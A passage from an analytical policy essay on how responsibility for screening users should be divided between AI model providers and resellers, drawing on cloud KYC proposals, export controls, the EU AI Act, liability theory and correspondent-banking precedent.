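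When a customer matches a warning, the member should review the account before deciding whether to ban it. If 5% of 1,000 account warnings were wrong and every member banned matching customers automatically, 50 people could lose access to all the leading models at once. The reviewer should look for evidence in the member's own records, and the member should decide alone whether to serve the customer. Sales staff shouldn't see the warnings, and members shouldn't exchange prices or sales figures.

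A company that discovers a mistake should withdraw its warning within a day, and the operator should tell every member that received a match. If a member refuses a customer after a match, the customer should normally learn that a shared warning played a part, but not the details of how the company detected the abuse. In a serious case, police could ask for a delay in telling the customer. If the customer appeals, somebody independent of the company that sent the warning should examine the evidence. If the company can't produce any within ten days, the operator should delete the entry.

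## Do cloud and AI rules already divide the duty between provider and reseller?

The main US and EU rules on AI don't specify whether a provider or a reseller must identify the people who use a model. A US proposal from January 2024 came closest. It would have required cloud companies to check their foreign customers and make foreign resellers do the same, but it never took effect. Newer export rules require some checks on people who use advanced chips remotely, while the EU's AI Act mostly requires companies to give each other information.

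### The cloud customer-identification proposal

In January 2021, Executive Order 13984 told the Commerce Department to propose rules for identifying foreign customers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the rental of computing power, storage or networks on which customers can run their own software. Foreign hackers had been renting American servers, attacking from them and quickly moving to new ones. Some went through foreign resellers that might not know who their customers were. In October 2023, Executive Order 14110 told Commerce to cover those resellers too. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), from Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, proposed rules under both orders.

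The *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, in AGORA, would have required each cloud provider and reseller to have a written customer identification program. If a cloud company in Seattle rented servers to a reseller in São Paulo, which rented one to a software firm in Lisbon, the Seattle company would have had to identify the reseller, and the reseller would have had to identify the Lisbon firm. Before opening the firm's account, the reseller would have had to collect its name, address, source of payment, email address, phone number and internet addresses, and identify anyone who owned at least 25% of the firm or exercised substantial control over it.

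The reseller then had to verify these identities, using documents or other methods, well enough to form a "reasonable belief" about them. US banks must meet the same standard. Commerce left out national identification numbers because earlier comments had persuaded it that verifying them would be too burdensome.

The Commerce Department treated a US reseller as a cloud company with the full set of duties. The reseller could adopt its supplier's written program, but it remained responsible for verifying its foreign customers. The rule did not cover customers who turned out to be American with no foreign owners.

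### What the US company owed for its foreign resellers

The Seattle company wouldn't normally have received the Lisbon firm's file. It would have had to:

- make sure the São Paulo reseller had a suitable written program and followed it;
- notify Commerce before supplying any new foreign reseller;
- give Commerce a copy of a reseller's program within ten calendar days of a request;
- certify each reseller's program every year, and report how many foreign customers the reseller had not verified.

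This resembles the New York bank's review of the Ugandan bank. Commerce would also have partly replaced the missing supervisor, because it could have read a reseller's program and demanded corrections. But its compliance assessments were to cover the US companies, so it might rarely have learned whether a reseller in São Paulo followed its own program.

Resellers would have had to pass customers' names to the US company in one situation, when a foreign customer used the servers to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The reseller would have had to report the customer and the training run to the US company within 15 days, and the US company would have had to send that report to Commerce within 30 days of the transaction.

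The rule was less clear about when to drop a reseller. If the Seattle company received evidence that the reseller wasn't following its program, it had to take steps to close the account. It had to end the relationship within 30 days if it knew that the reseller hadn't fixed the problem, or if continuing would increase the risk of abuse. Commerce's explanation of the rule was stricter and seemed to require termination within 30 days on the evidence alone. A reseller with one careless employee and thousands of honest customers might keep its account under the rule's text but lose it under Commerce's explanation.

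The two documents also differ on resellers that have no account of their own with a US cloud company. Commerce's explanation defines a foreign reseller as a firm with such an account, but the rule's definition doesn't specify whose account it must be. If the Lisbon firm rented its server to somebody else, it would be a foreign reseller only under the rule's broader wording.

A US company that kept dealing with a reseller that had no working program could have faced a civil penalty of the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction. A willful violation could have led to prison. As in the Western Union case, the US company would have been at fault for its own decision to keep the reseller. The rule didn't expressly make it liable for every false name the reseller accepted.

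Commerce could also have restricted the accounts of a particular foreign reseller or a whole country, much as the Treasury does under section 311. But US companies would have had at least 180 days to comply, long enough for a hacker to change servers many times.

### Monitoring in exchange for fewer identity checks

A cloud company could have asked Commerce to exempt it, or one of its foreign resellers, from most of these duties, but not from the duty to report AI training. The company would have needed a program for detecting and responding to warning signs, such as suspicious identity documents or unusual account activity. Commerce would also have considered whether the company oversaw its resellers effectively, shared data with other companies and cooperated voluntarily with the police.

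In effect, Commerce was willing to accept good monitoring in place of screening. This makes some sense, because a hacker with a stolen passport can pass an identity check, but monitoring can still detect what the hacker does afterwards. The drawback is that if investigators find an account used to attack a hospital, the cloud company may have no verified name to give them.

### Objections, and where the proposal stands

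i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, told Commerce that it had "grave concerns". It expected the rule to harm a wide range of companies, the privacy and security of internet users and, in the end, national security itself. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) came from a technology think tank that shared the government's goal but thought the measures would be ineffective.

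Commerce had heard similar objections in 2021, when it asked for ideas and received 21 comments. Some respondents thought skilled hackers would easily get around identity checks. Most expected substantial costs, and some warned that the power to restrict accounts would drive foreign customers to foreign cloud companies. Others wanted Commerce to go further and opposed any exemptions.

The first objection is also serious for AI, because account suppliers readily replace the accounts that relays lose. But it is a better argument against relying on identity checks alone than against having them, since hackers at least pay more if they have to buy a new identity for each account. The warning about lost customers is plausible, but it usually comes from the companies that would lose them.

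The proposal lost half of its legal basis in January 2025, when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which contained the instruction to cover foreign resellers. Commerce might still find authority in Executive Order 13984, which also mentions people who sublease cloud services. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and proposals, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy collected in March 2025. Commerce has since turned to export controls.

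Even a final rule would probably have missed most AI resellers, because IaaS customers can run their own software, while someone who sends prompts to Claude can only use the model Anthropic supplies. A company that rented a server to run Kimi would be covered, but a wrapper that bought access to Claude probably wouldn't be. This is arguable, because Commerce read its definition of IaaS broadly enough to include services that only forward internet traffic.

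### Export rules on remote access

US export controls traditionally apply to goods, software and technology that leave the country. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Commerce Department decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that these controls didn't cover computing power supplied through the cloud. A Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced American chip could therefore rent one in a third country. Two rules issued in 2026 narrow that gap, and both rely on intermediaries to check customers.

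The first concerns sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. Under the rule, published in the Federal Register in January, an exporter seeking a license must certify that the buyer will use rigorous customer checks to keep unauthorized people from using the chips remotely. The exporter must also list any remote users that are based, or have a parent company based, in China, Russia or six other places. This resembles the rules on payable-through accounts because Commerce asks about the people who will have direct access as well as the buyer.

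A weakness of the January rule, however, is that it relies on the exporter to describe and certify the buyer's customer checks in its application. The exporter may have little idea how well those checks work, and it wants the sale to go through. Commerce requires an independent laboratory with no financial interest in the sale to test the chips' performance, but it sets no similar test for the customer checks.

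The second rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026, although Commerce is accepting comments until January. It requires a license to send advanced chips to a data center if the sender knows that the center will give certain foreign companies a large amount of computing power, directly or indirectly. These are companies with headquarters or a parent company in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China. Chip exporters and data centers must investigate their customers, including who owns them.

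Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing speed. The January rule covers chips rated below 21,000 units, so it would take more than 570 of them to reach the threshold. The duty also continues after the sale, so a data center that begins serving such a company above the threshold a year later needs a license then. Centers that were already doing so have 90 days to get one.

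The word "indirectly" matters most for resellers. Suppose the operator of a data center in Malaysia rents 2,000 chips to a cloud company in Singapore, which rents them to the local subsidiary of a Chinese group. The operator's customer is Singaporean, but the operator still has to find out who is using the chips. FATF doesn't expect that much of a correspondent bank. Not asking wouldn't protect the operator either, because export law treats willful avoidance of the facts as evidence of knowledge.

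Neither rule covers an ordinary wrapper, because both apply to the export and later use of chips, which a wrapper neither owns nor rents out. A customer in Shanghai who buys a few thousand answers from a relay also uses far too little computing power to cross the November threshold.

Commerce has also used export controls against models themselves. On June 12, 2026, it made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1, according to an October analysis in Lawfare. Acting against the company at the top of the chain can cut off everyone who depends on it, but it does not establish whom a reseller should check once the model is back on sale.

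### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides duties by what each company makes. The developer of a general-purpose model such as Claude is the model's provider. A company that builds the model into a product is a "downstream provider" and is responsible for the product. If the coding assistant built on Claude goes on sale in Germany, Anthropic has duties for the model and the assistant's maker has duties for the assistant.

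#### Duties to give information

Under Article 53, Anthropic must give the assistant's maker documents that explain what the model can and can't do, how to build it into a product and which usage policy applies. Under Article 50, the maker must design the assistant so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. Neither company has to find out who those people are. Unlike in correspondent banking, the information goes down the chain, from Anthropic to the maker and then to the public.

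The code of practice for general-purpose models, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Developers that sign it promise to answer a product maker's request for more information, normally within 14 days. The code sets no deadline for a product maker to answer a developer's question about a user.

#### Duties to control risk

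Article 55 goes further for the most powerful models. Their developers must assess and reduce serious risks, including those from the model's use, and track and report serious incidents. These duties should cover harm that someone causes through a wrapper, because they apply regardless of who sold the access. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

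But the Act leaves the choice of safeguards largely to the developer. The code of practice lists limiting access to vetted users as one example, alongside filtering the model's inputs and outputs. A developer can therefore comply without vetting anyone, if its other safeguards are good enough. A developer that relied on vetting would struggle to defend it as a safeguard if anybody could reach the same model through a wrapper that asked only for an email address.

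The Act also has monitoring rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, but they won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. A company whose wrapper turned a general model into a hiring tool would become the provider of a high-risk system, and an employer using the tool would have to monitor how it worked and keep its logs for at least six months. These rules are meant to catch tools that treat applicants unfairly and would do little to detect a customer who wanted to write malware.

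Cloud platforms and aggregators fit the Act's categories less well. The Act defines a distributor as a company that makes an AI *system* available, and a model alone does not count as a system. OpenRouter mainly passes requests to other companies' models, so for much of its business it may be neither a distributor nor a downstream provider. A reseller that retrains a model can become the provider of the modified version, but the Commission's guidelines suggest that this happens only when the retraining uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, which is far more than an ordinary wrapper uses.

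### US state laws and the White House accord

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers companies that train very large models, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish their safety policies and report critical safety incidents to the state. The law doesn't cover a company that only resells another company's model, however large the reseller is.

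An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. Like the federal cloud proposal, it was aimed at people who train models and would not have covered a wrapper's users.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also covers large developers. It creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, the regulator that penalized Habib and Deutsche Bank over their correspondent accounts. The department knows a good deal about intermediaries, but the act contains no rule on AI resellers for it to enforce.

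Some state laws on particular products bind wrappers. California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, applies to the company that offers the chatbot to the public, even if another company built the model. The law requires that company to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to give extra protection to users it knows are children, but it doesn't require the company to verify anyone's identity.

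The White House accord of September 29, 2026 is a set of voluntary commitments. On December 3, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The six don't include Amazon and Microsoft, which both give customers access to Claude. The announced steps concern each company's own controls and don't require auditors to examine how Anthropic supervises its resellers, though an auditor could choose to do so.

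| Instrument | Legal force | Who is bound | Identity checks or monitoring of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud customer-identification proposal, 2024 | None, because it is still a proposal | Would bind US cloud companies and US resellers, and foreign resellers through them | Identity checks, with monitoring as an alternative for exempt companies |
| Chip export rule, January 2026 | Binding | Exporters seeking a license, and buyers through the exporter's certification | Identity checks on remote users |
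| Remote access rule, November 2026 | Binding, and open to comment | Chip exporters and data centers | Identity and ownership checks, and monitoring for changes in use |
| Action against Anthropic's models, June 2026 | Binding until the models returned in July | Anthropic | Neither |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Binding | Model developers | Neither by name, though developers of the most powerful models must track serious incidents |
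| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Law, but not yet applicable | Product makers and the businesses that use their products | Monitoring of the system, with no general identity check |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Developers that sign it | Neither is compulsory; vetting users and filtering requests are options |
| California SB 53 | Binding | Developers of very large models | Neither |
| New York RAISE Act | Due to bind from January 2027 | Large developers | Neither |
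| California SB 243 | Binding | Companies that offer companion chatbots | No identity checks; some attention to users' safety |
| White House accord, 2026 | Voluntary | Companies that signed it | Neither in the steps announced in December |

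## How should screening be divided between AI providers and resellers?

Current law leaves AI providers and resellers largely free to decide who checks the people using a resold model. There are four main ways to divide the responsibility. The provider could always answer for the harm users cause, or the reseller could answer for it alone. The law could protect a provider that had vetted and monitored its reseller. Finally, each firm could answer for the tasks it can perform.

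Screening is difficult to divide because no firm sees the whole supply chain, a limit that *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) calls an "accountability horizon". According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), the companies that build on a model are also often smaller and less technically capable than its developer, yet they adapt it to the settings where harm occurs.

### The provider always answers

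Suppose a user of a coding assistant built on Claude writes malware that shuts down a hospital's computers. If providers were always liable for such harm, the hospital could recover its losses from Anthropic, however careful Anthropic had been. Anthropic could pay far more than the assistant's maker, and it could improve its filters for every reseller at once.

Product liability law offers a partial model. In the United States, a person injured by a defective product can generally sue any business in the chain that sold it, from the manufacturer to the shop. *AI and Consumer Rights in India Working Paper* (2026) suggests this approach could be useful for AI, where it is hard to decide whether liability should fall on the company that wrote a diagnostic program, the firm that put it in a medical device or the hospital that relied on it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the EU's revised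 Product Liability Directive extends strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, to the makers of defective components and software. But a model that writes working code for a criminal isn't obviously defective, so product liability law might not help a hospital harmed by that code.

Anthropic would also bear the consequences of poor checks on people it can't see. It might respond by demanding every user's name or by refusing small resellers. Because the consequences would fall on Anthropic, the assistant's maker would have less reason to check anyone.

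Anthropic could respond by requiring checks in its contracts and recovering its losses from resellers that skipped them. Shavell's *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) explains when this works. A firm that is liable for harm caused by another will insist on better care if it can observe how careful the other firm is. If it can't, making it liable for only part of the harm may be better. It is therefore easier to justify holding Anthropic fully liable for a distributor it supervises closely than for a wrapper on Bedrock whose prompts it can't read.

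### The reseller alone answers

Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, argues in detail for giving more authority to deployers, the organizations that put AI to use. Wang contrasts two theories. Under "frontier-provider sovereignty", the company that built the model has special authority because it sees dangerous capabilities first. Under "action-centered deployer sovereignty", the deployer decides whether an important action goes ahead because it knows the circumstances and bears the consequences. For example, if an AI agent changes the settings of a company's payment system, the provider may see only a command, while the company knows whether the change needed approval and what could break.

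Wang compared official frameworks from the EU, the United States, Singapore, Japan and Canada. None gave the provider exclusive authority, and the US and Singaporean frameworks leaned strongly toward the deployer. Wang acknowledged a risk of bias because the paper is close to the implementation of one system for approving and recording AI agents' actions.

The principle that authority should follow consequences fits a company that uses AI in its own business better than one that resells it. A company suffers if its own agent breaks its payment system, but if a customer uses a reseller's coding assistant to attack a hospital, the hospital suffers and the reseller has already collected the subscription. The principle therefore gives little support for leaving resellers in sole charge of screening.

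A reseller also can't repair the model and may be unable to pay for the harm. Wang cites an IBM survey in which two thirds of chief information and technology officers had to answer for AI systems they didn't fully control. A large reseller could realistically buy insurance, or choose another provider if it doesn't like the model's safeguards, as defenders of sole reseller responsibility could point out. But a small one has little bargaining power with the few companies that supply the best models.

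### The provider is protected if it vetted and monitored the reseller

A law could protect Anthropic from liability for a user's conduct if Anthropic had properly reviewed the reseller and continued to monitor it. FATF expects correspondent banks to monitor their respondent banks but offers no immunity in return, so this protection would need a provision like the US safe harbor for shared identity checks.

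The main benefit is that Anthropic would know exactly which checks will protect it, so it would have less reason to refuse a small reseller whose risks it could manage.

But Anthropic might collect the right documents and then stop paying attention. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, warn in *Position* that rules about how a company organizes its safety work can turn into "formalistic compliance". The hospital could also recover nothing if Anthropic were protected from liability and the reseller could not pay.

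Lawmakers could reduce the first problem by tying the protection to results, so that Anthropic might lose it for ignoring a warning or for keeping a reseller that repeatedly accepted defective trial sign-ups. The second problem needs a separate solution, because the hospital would still have bills to pay even if the vetting was good. Lawmakers could limit the protection to sales through resellers with enough insurance.

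### Each firm answers for the tasks it can perform

*Law at the Speed of AI* treats an AI product as a stack of layers, from the computing power it runs on to the records of what it did. Each firm would be liable for failures in the layers it controls. Anthropic would be responsible for its filters, and the assistant's maker for checking users, keeping logs and suspending accounts. On Bedrock, AWS would be responsible for reviewing the prompts that only it can see. A contract naming the assistant's maker as owner of the whole product wouldn't by itself make that firm responsible for Anthropic's layers.

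Wang proposes a similar division, in which the provider decides whether a dangerous capability is available at all, the deployer decides whether a particular action goes ahead, and both must approve an action that raises both kinds of risk.

Each firm's share could also depend on what it does. According to *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026), if another company removes a developer's safeguards, the developer should be less liable and that company or the user more liable. Goemans and colleagues think a product's maker should take some responsibility when the product is much more capable than its underlying model, as an advanced coding assistant might be, but they don't expect the same safety work from every language-learning app.

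It is hard to prove whose task failed. The banks that worked with Synapse each had a reason to say the customers were somebody else's, and AI companies could do the same. The hospital may be unable to show whether a better ID check or a better filter would have stopped the attack. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* suggests borrowing from US law on cleaning up polluted sites, making each contributor liable for its share unless it can show otherwise. This seems fair for AI because the firms, not the hospital, have the logs.

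The same paper cites the US vaccine injury fund, which pays about 60% of its awards through settlements in which the government makes no finding that a vaccine caused the injury. A similar fund could compensate people who can't trace an attack to any company. It would do less to make individual companies careful, unless those with worse records had to pay more into it.

### Who can detect, stop and pay

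| Allocation | Cheap detection | Power to stop the user | Money for victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider always answers | Good for dangerous requests, poor for false identities | Strong if the provider runs the model and can tell users apart | Usually good |
| The reseller alone answers | Good for false identities, poor for patterns across several resellers | Strong over its own users, but they can move to another reseller | Poor if the reseller is small |
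| The provider is protected | Good if the vetting is more than paperwork | Strong if losing access is a real threat to the reseller | Poor unless the reseller has insurance |
| Each answers for its own tasks | Best if the firms share warnings | Both can act | Good for the provider's share, uncertain for the reseller's |

A reseller can check users with little extra work because it already handles sign-up and payment, while a provider can detect dangerous requests efficiently because it can use the same filters for every reseller. But the provider's advantage depends on its access to prompts. Ansari found that OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, but offers some customers an option that excludes their content from the logs and another that retains no data. For those customers, the reseller has to do more of the screening.

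Dividing screening tasks between the provider and the reseller best matches each firm's duties to its abilities. But the value of this division depends on whether the two firms catch different people, and on what happens when the reseller can't pay its share.

### Ten abusers among 100,000 users

Suppose a reseller has 100,000 users, and 10 of them want to use the model to cause serious harm. The reseller's checks catch 60% of abusers, and the provider's monitoring catches 50%. These figures are only illustrative.

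Of ten abusers, the reseller alone would catch six and the provider alone would catch five. If the two firms' misses are independent, the provider catches half of the four who get past the reseller, and two go undetected. If the provider can catch only people the reseller also catches, its monitoring adds nothing and four go undetected. At best, the provider catches all four that the reseller missed, and none go undetected.

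The reseller's identity checks and the provider's monitoring use different evidence, so their mistakes are likely to be partly independent. Someone who passes the identity check with a genuine passport may ask openly for malware, which the provider can notice. But a careful abuser might get past both firms by buying another person's identity and splitting the job into harmless-looking requests. If both firms relied mainly on the same list of stolen cards, they would tend to miss the same people.

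The firms may not notice this overlap. The reseller turns away its six abusers at sign-up, so the provider never sees them. If those are the only people the provider could have caught, it will find no abuse and may conclude there is none. The firms could test for this by creating accounts with convincing identities and sending harmless test prompts that the provider should flag.

Overlap between the reseller's and the provider's checks also affects honest users. Suppose the reseller wrongly rejects 1% of them and the provider's monitoring wrongly flags 0.1%. The reseller turns away about 1,000 innocent people to catch six abusers. The provider then flags about 100 more innocent people, and if its monitoring only duplicates the reseller's work, it catches no additional abusers.

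*Cross-border payments* (Smets, 2025), a speech for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), describes how each bank in a payment chain does its own compliance checks, which duplicates a lot of work and adds cost and delay. A BIS project called Mandala is testing a system in which one bank does the checks and issues a proof that the others can verify.

### A reseller that can't pay

Shavell (1986) explains in *The Judgment Proof Problem* why liability has little effect on someone who can't pay. A person with $30,000 will treat an accident that creates $100,000 of liability like one that creates $30,000, because they can't lose more than they have.

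Shavell later expressed this as a formula. A firm that is liable for any harm it causes chooses its level of care, x, to minimize:

x + p(x) × min(y, h)

Here x is both the level of care and its cost, p(x) is the probability of harm at that level of care, y is the firm's assets and h is the size of the harm. Society would be better off if the firm minimized x + p(x) × h. When the firm's assets are smaller than the harm, it ignores the part it couldn't pay. It then takes too little care and may enter a business that does more harm than good.

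Suppose a reseller has $100,000 and a 1% chance each year of becoming liable for a $1 million attack. These amounts come from Shavell. The expected harm is $10,000 a year, but the reseller expects to pay only $1,000 because it can't pay more than it has. A better sign-up check that lowered the chance to 0.9% would prevent $1,000 of expected harm but save the reseller only $100. If the check cost $400, the reseller wouldn't buy it. If the attack caused $10 million in damage, the check would prevent ten times as much expected harm, but the reseller would still save only $100.

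#### Insurance

If the reseller has to buy $500,000 of insurance, a fair premium is $5,000 a year. An insurer that can observe the better check will reduce the premium by $500, so the reseller now has a reason to spend $400 on the check.

If an insurer can't observe whether a reseller checks its customers, it will charge the same premium either way. Insurance can then make screening worse, because the reseller has less of its own money at risk. The insurer would therefore want evidence of screening, such as the results of trial sign-ups, which the AI provider could supply with the reseller's consent.

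#### A bond

A bond would be money that the reseller sets aside and loses if its poor checks contribute to serious harm. The reseller's own money stays at risk, so a bond doesn't weaken its incentive to check customers carefully, the way badly designed insurance can. A bond also keeps the owners from taking the money out before a victim sues.

But a bond pays victims only up to its value, and a large one would exclude honest small companies. Shavell gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage but has expected losses of only $100,000. A rule requiring $2 million in assets would shut out owners who had less, even if they were willing to pay for the expected losses. In Shavell's model, the best minimum asset requirement is always less than the full possible harm.

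These requirements make most sense when the victims are not the reseller's customers. Customers can take a reseller's poor controls into account before they buy, but a victim such as a hospital never chose to deal with the reseller.

#### A clear standard of care

The legal standard also affects whether a poor reseller runs the $400 check. Under strict liability, the check only makes the reseller less likely to have to pay, whereas under a negligence rule, a reseller that takes reasonable care owes nothing. If the check is all that reasonable care requires, the reseller will spend $400 to avoid $1,000 of expected liability, even without insurance. A published list of required checks could therefore influence many resellers that could never pay for the damage from a major attack, though not those with almost nothing to lose.

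Making the provider pay whatever the reseller can't would protect victims better. But Shavell cites research suggesting that firms liable for others may reduce their own capital to limit what they can lose. A provider might similarly sell through a subsidiary with little money.

### The cost of pushing duties upstream

Banks' experience suggests that an upstream firm may respond to a larger burden by leaving. BIS's *On the global retreat of correspondent banks* measured the decline in correspondent banking using records from SWIFT, the interbank payment messaging network. Correspondents had become less willing to take on new respondents and had dropped some existing ones. Central Banking's *BIS research finds 20% drop in active correspondent banks* reported that the number of active correspondents fell by 20% between 2011 and 2018, with losses in nearly every country. Central Banking's later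 *CPMI tracks further decline in correspondent banking* put the fall at 22%, with the largest drop in Latin America and the smallest in North America.

The Payments Association, citing BIS, reported a total fall of 25% by 2020. Trade Treasury Payments' *Engineering resilience* reports a fall of about a quarter from 2011 to 2022 and a slower decline since then.

The BIS measure behind these figures counts a bank once for each pair of countries it connects, so a bank that stopped serving ten countries could lower the count by ten. The figures therefore don't mean that a quarter of all correspondent banks closed or left the business. In 2020, the number of relationships fell by 4%, but the value of cross-border payments rose by 2% and their volume by 7%.

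Customer checks are only one cause. FATF also lists:

- low profits, which lead some banks to drop respondents whatever their risk;
- fear of damage to a bank's reputation, of liability and of large penalties;
- a lower appetite for risk;
- the cost of complying with conflicting regulations and a growing number of sanctions;
- confusion over whether banks had to know their customers' customers.

Several of these causes reinforce each other, since expensive checks also make a small respondent less profitable. The figures therefore can't show how many relationships would have survived if correspondents had faced fewer duties.

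The Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system, found that the decline in correspondent banking had lengthened payment chains and concentrated the business in fewer banks (reported in ABA Banking Journal, 2018). The failure of one bank could then do more damage. Smets cited BIS research showing that payments cost more in countries with less access to correspondents.

Something similar could happen with AI. If Anthropic dropped its small resellers, many would buy Claude through a large aggregator instead. That would add another firm to the chain, and Anthropic would know less about the users.

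The IMF (2017) recommended that countries losing correspondent banks first help their own banks manage risk better and remove obstacles to sharing information. It expected measures aimed at correspondents' profits to have less effect. This suggests that AI providers should give small resellers ready-made tools for sign-up checks and user codes before considering cutting them off.

### Small firms, competition and privacy

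A fixed cost per review hurts small resellers most. Suppose a full review costs Anthropic $20,000 a year, and Anthropic keeps 20 cents of every dollar a reseller spends. A reseller that spends $50,000 a year brings in $10,000, so Anthropic loses money by reviewing it. One that spends $5 million brings in $1 million. Anthropic would keep the large reseller and drop the small one even if the small one had better controls.

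Goemans and colleagues warn that licensing or other entry requirements may favor established companies and reduce competition and innovation. A duty to screen could also give providers an excuse to exclude resellers that compete with them. Wang considers greater provider authority risky because industry produced more than 90% of notable frontier models in 2025, while developers' average score on a transparency index fell from 58 to 40.

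Many small firms would not need a full review if the depth of each review matched the risk. The rest could share the cost of a single identity-checking service, provided the service was accountable for its mistakes and each reseller could still suspend its own users.

How screening is divided also affects users' privacy. A provider responsible for all screening will want users' names, but one responsible only for detecting suspicious patterns can often work with codes instead. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that AI agents carry credentials identifying a registered legal entity. Investigators could find the human behind the entity when necessary, but the other party to an ordinary transaction wouldn't learn who it was. A reseller could protect its users' identities in the same way.

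Goemans and colleagues suggest that a cloud company monitor selectively, inspecting particular logs only when several signals coincide, such as apparently dangerous content and a sudden rise in computing use. Even then, the company might not inspect the logs if the activity fits a verified user's legitimate work. This would spare many honest users, but it could miss a patient abuser who never caused a sudden rise in use.

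### What a court could learn from banks

If no law settles how screening is divided between Anthropic and the reseller, the hospital might sue Anthropic for negligence. The hospital would have to show that Anthropic owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the harm. Anthropic could argue that it had done what other AI companies do.

The leading answer to that defense comes from a case about tugboats. In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when two of the barges sank in a gale off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their masters had missed a forecast of stronger winds. Only one company on the coast supplied its tugs with receivers.

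In *The T.J. Hooper*, Judge Hand (1932) still held the tugs liable, because radios were cheap and reasonably reliable, and "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting useful devices. Hand thought reasonable care and common practice are the same in most cases, so custom remains important evidence, but courts, not the industry, decide what care requires.

User codes are a plausible equivalent of the radios. They cost little, OpenAI recommends them and some aggregators already send them. A provider that accepted millions of requests without user codes from a thin wrapper couldn't excuse this by pointing out that many of its competitors did the same.

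Banking rules would be weaker evidence. They bind banks, which follow them partly because the law requires it, so they don't show what AI companies customarily do. In the tugboat case, Hand also set aside a federal law on ships' radios because it required transmitters to call for help, not receivers to get the news. A court might likewise find that Congress wrote the anti-money-laundering rules for a purpose too different from preventing malware.

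The hospital could still cite banks' experience to show that intermediaries create a well-known risk and that an upstream firm can vet them at a reasonable cost. Anthropic could cite it in its defense, because FATF doesn't expect correspondents to check their respondents' customers, though that defense would be weaker for a thin wrapper.

The hospital might lose before the court reached any of this, because the court could find, as in *Licci*, that Anthropic had no duty to protect strangers from its customers' deliberate wrongs.

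Causation could be just as difficult to prove. The master of one of the tugs testified that he would certainly have taken shelter if he had received a forecast like the one he missed. The hospital would generally have to show that proper checks would more likely than not have stopped the attacker. In the earlier example, the reseller's 60% detection rate would barely support that claim, and the provider's 50% rate would not support it. Evidence about the particular attacker, such as an obviously forged passport or 20 accounts on one card, would be much more persuasive than either average.
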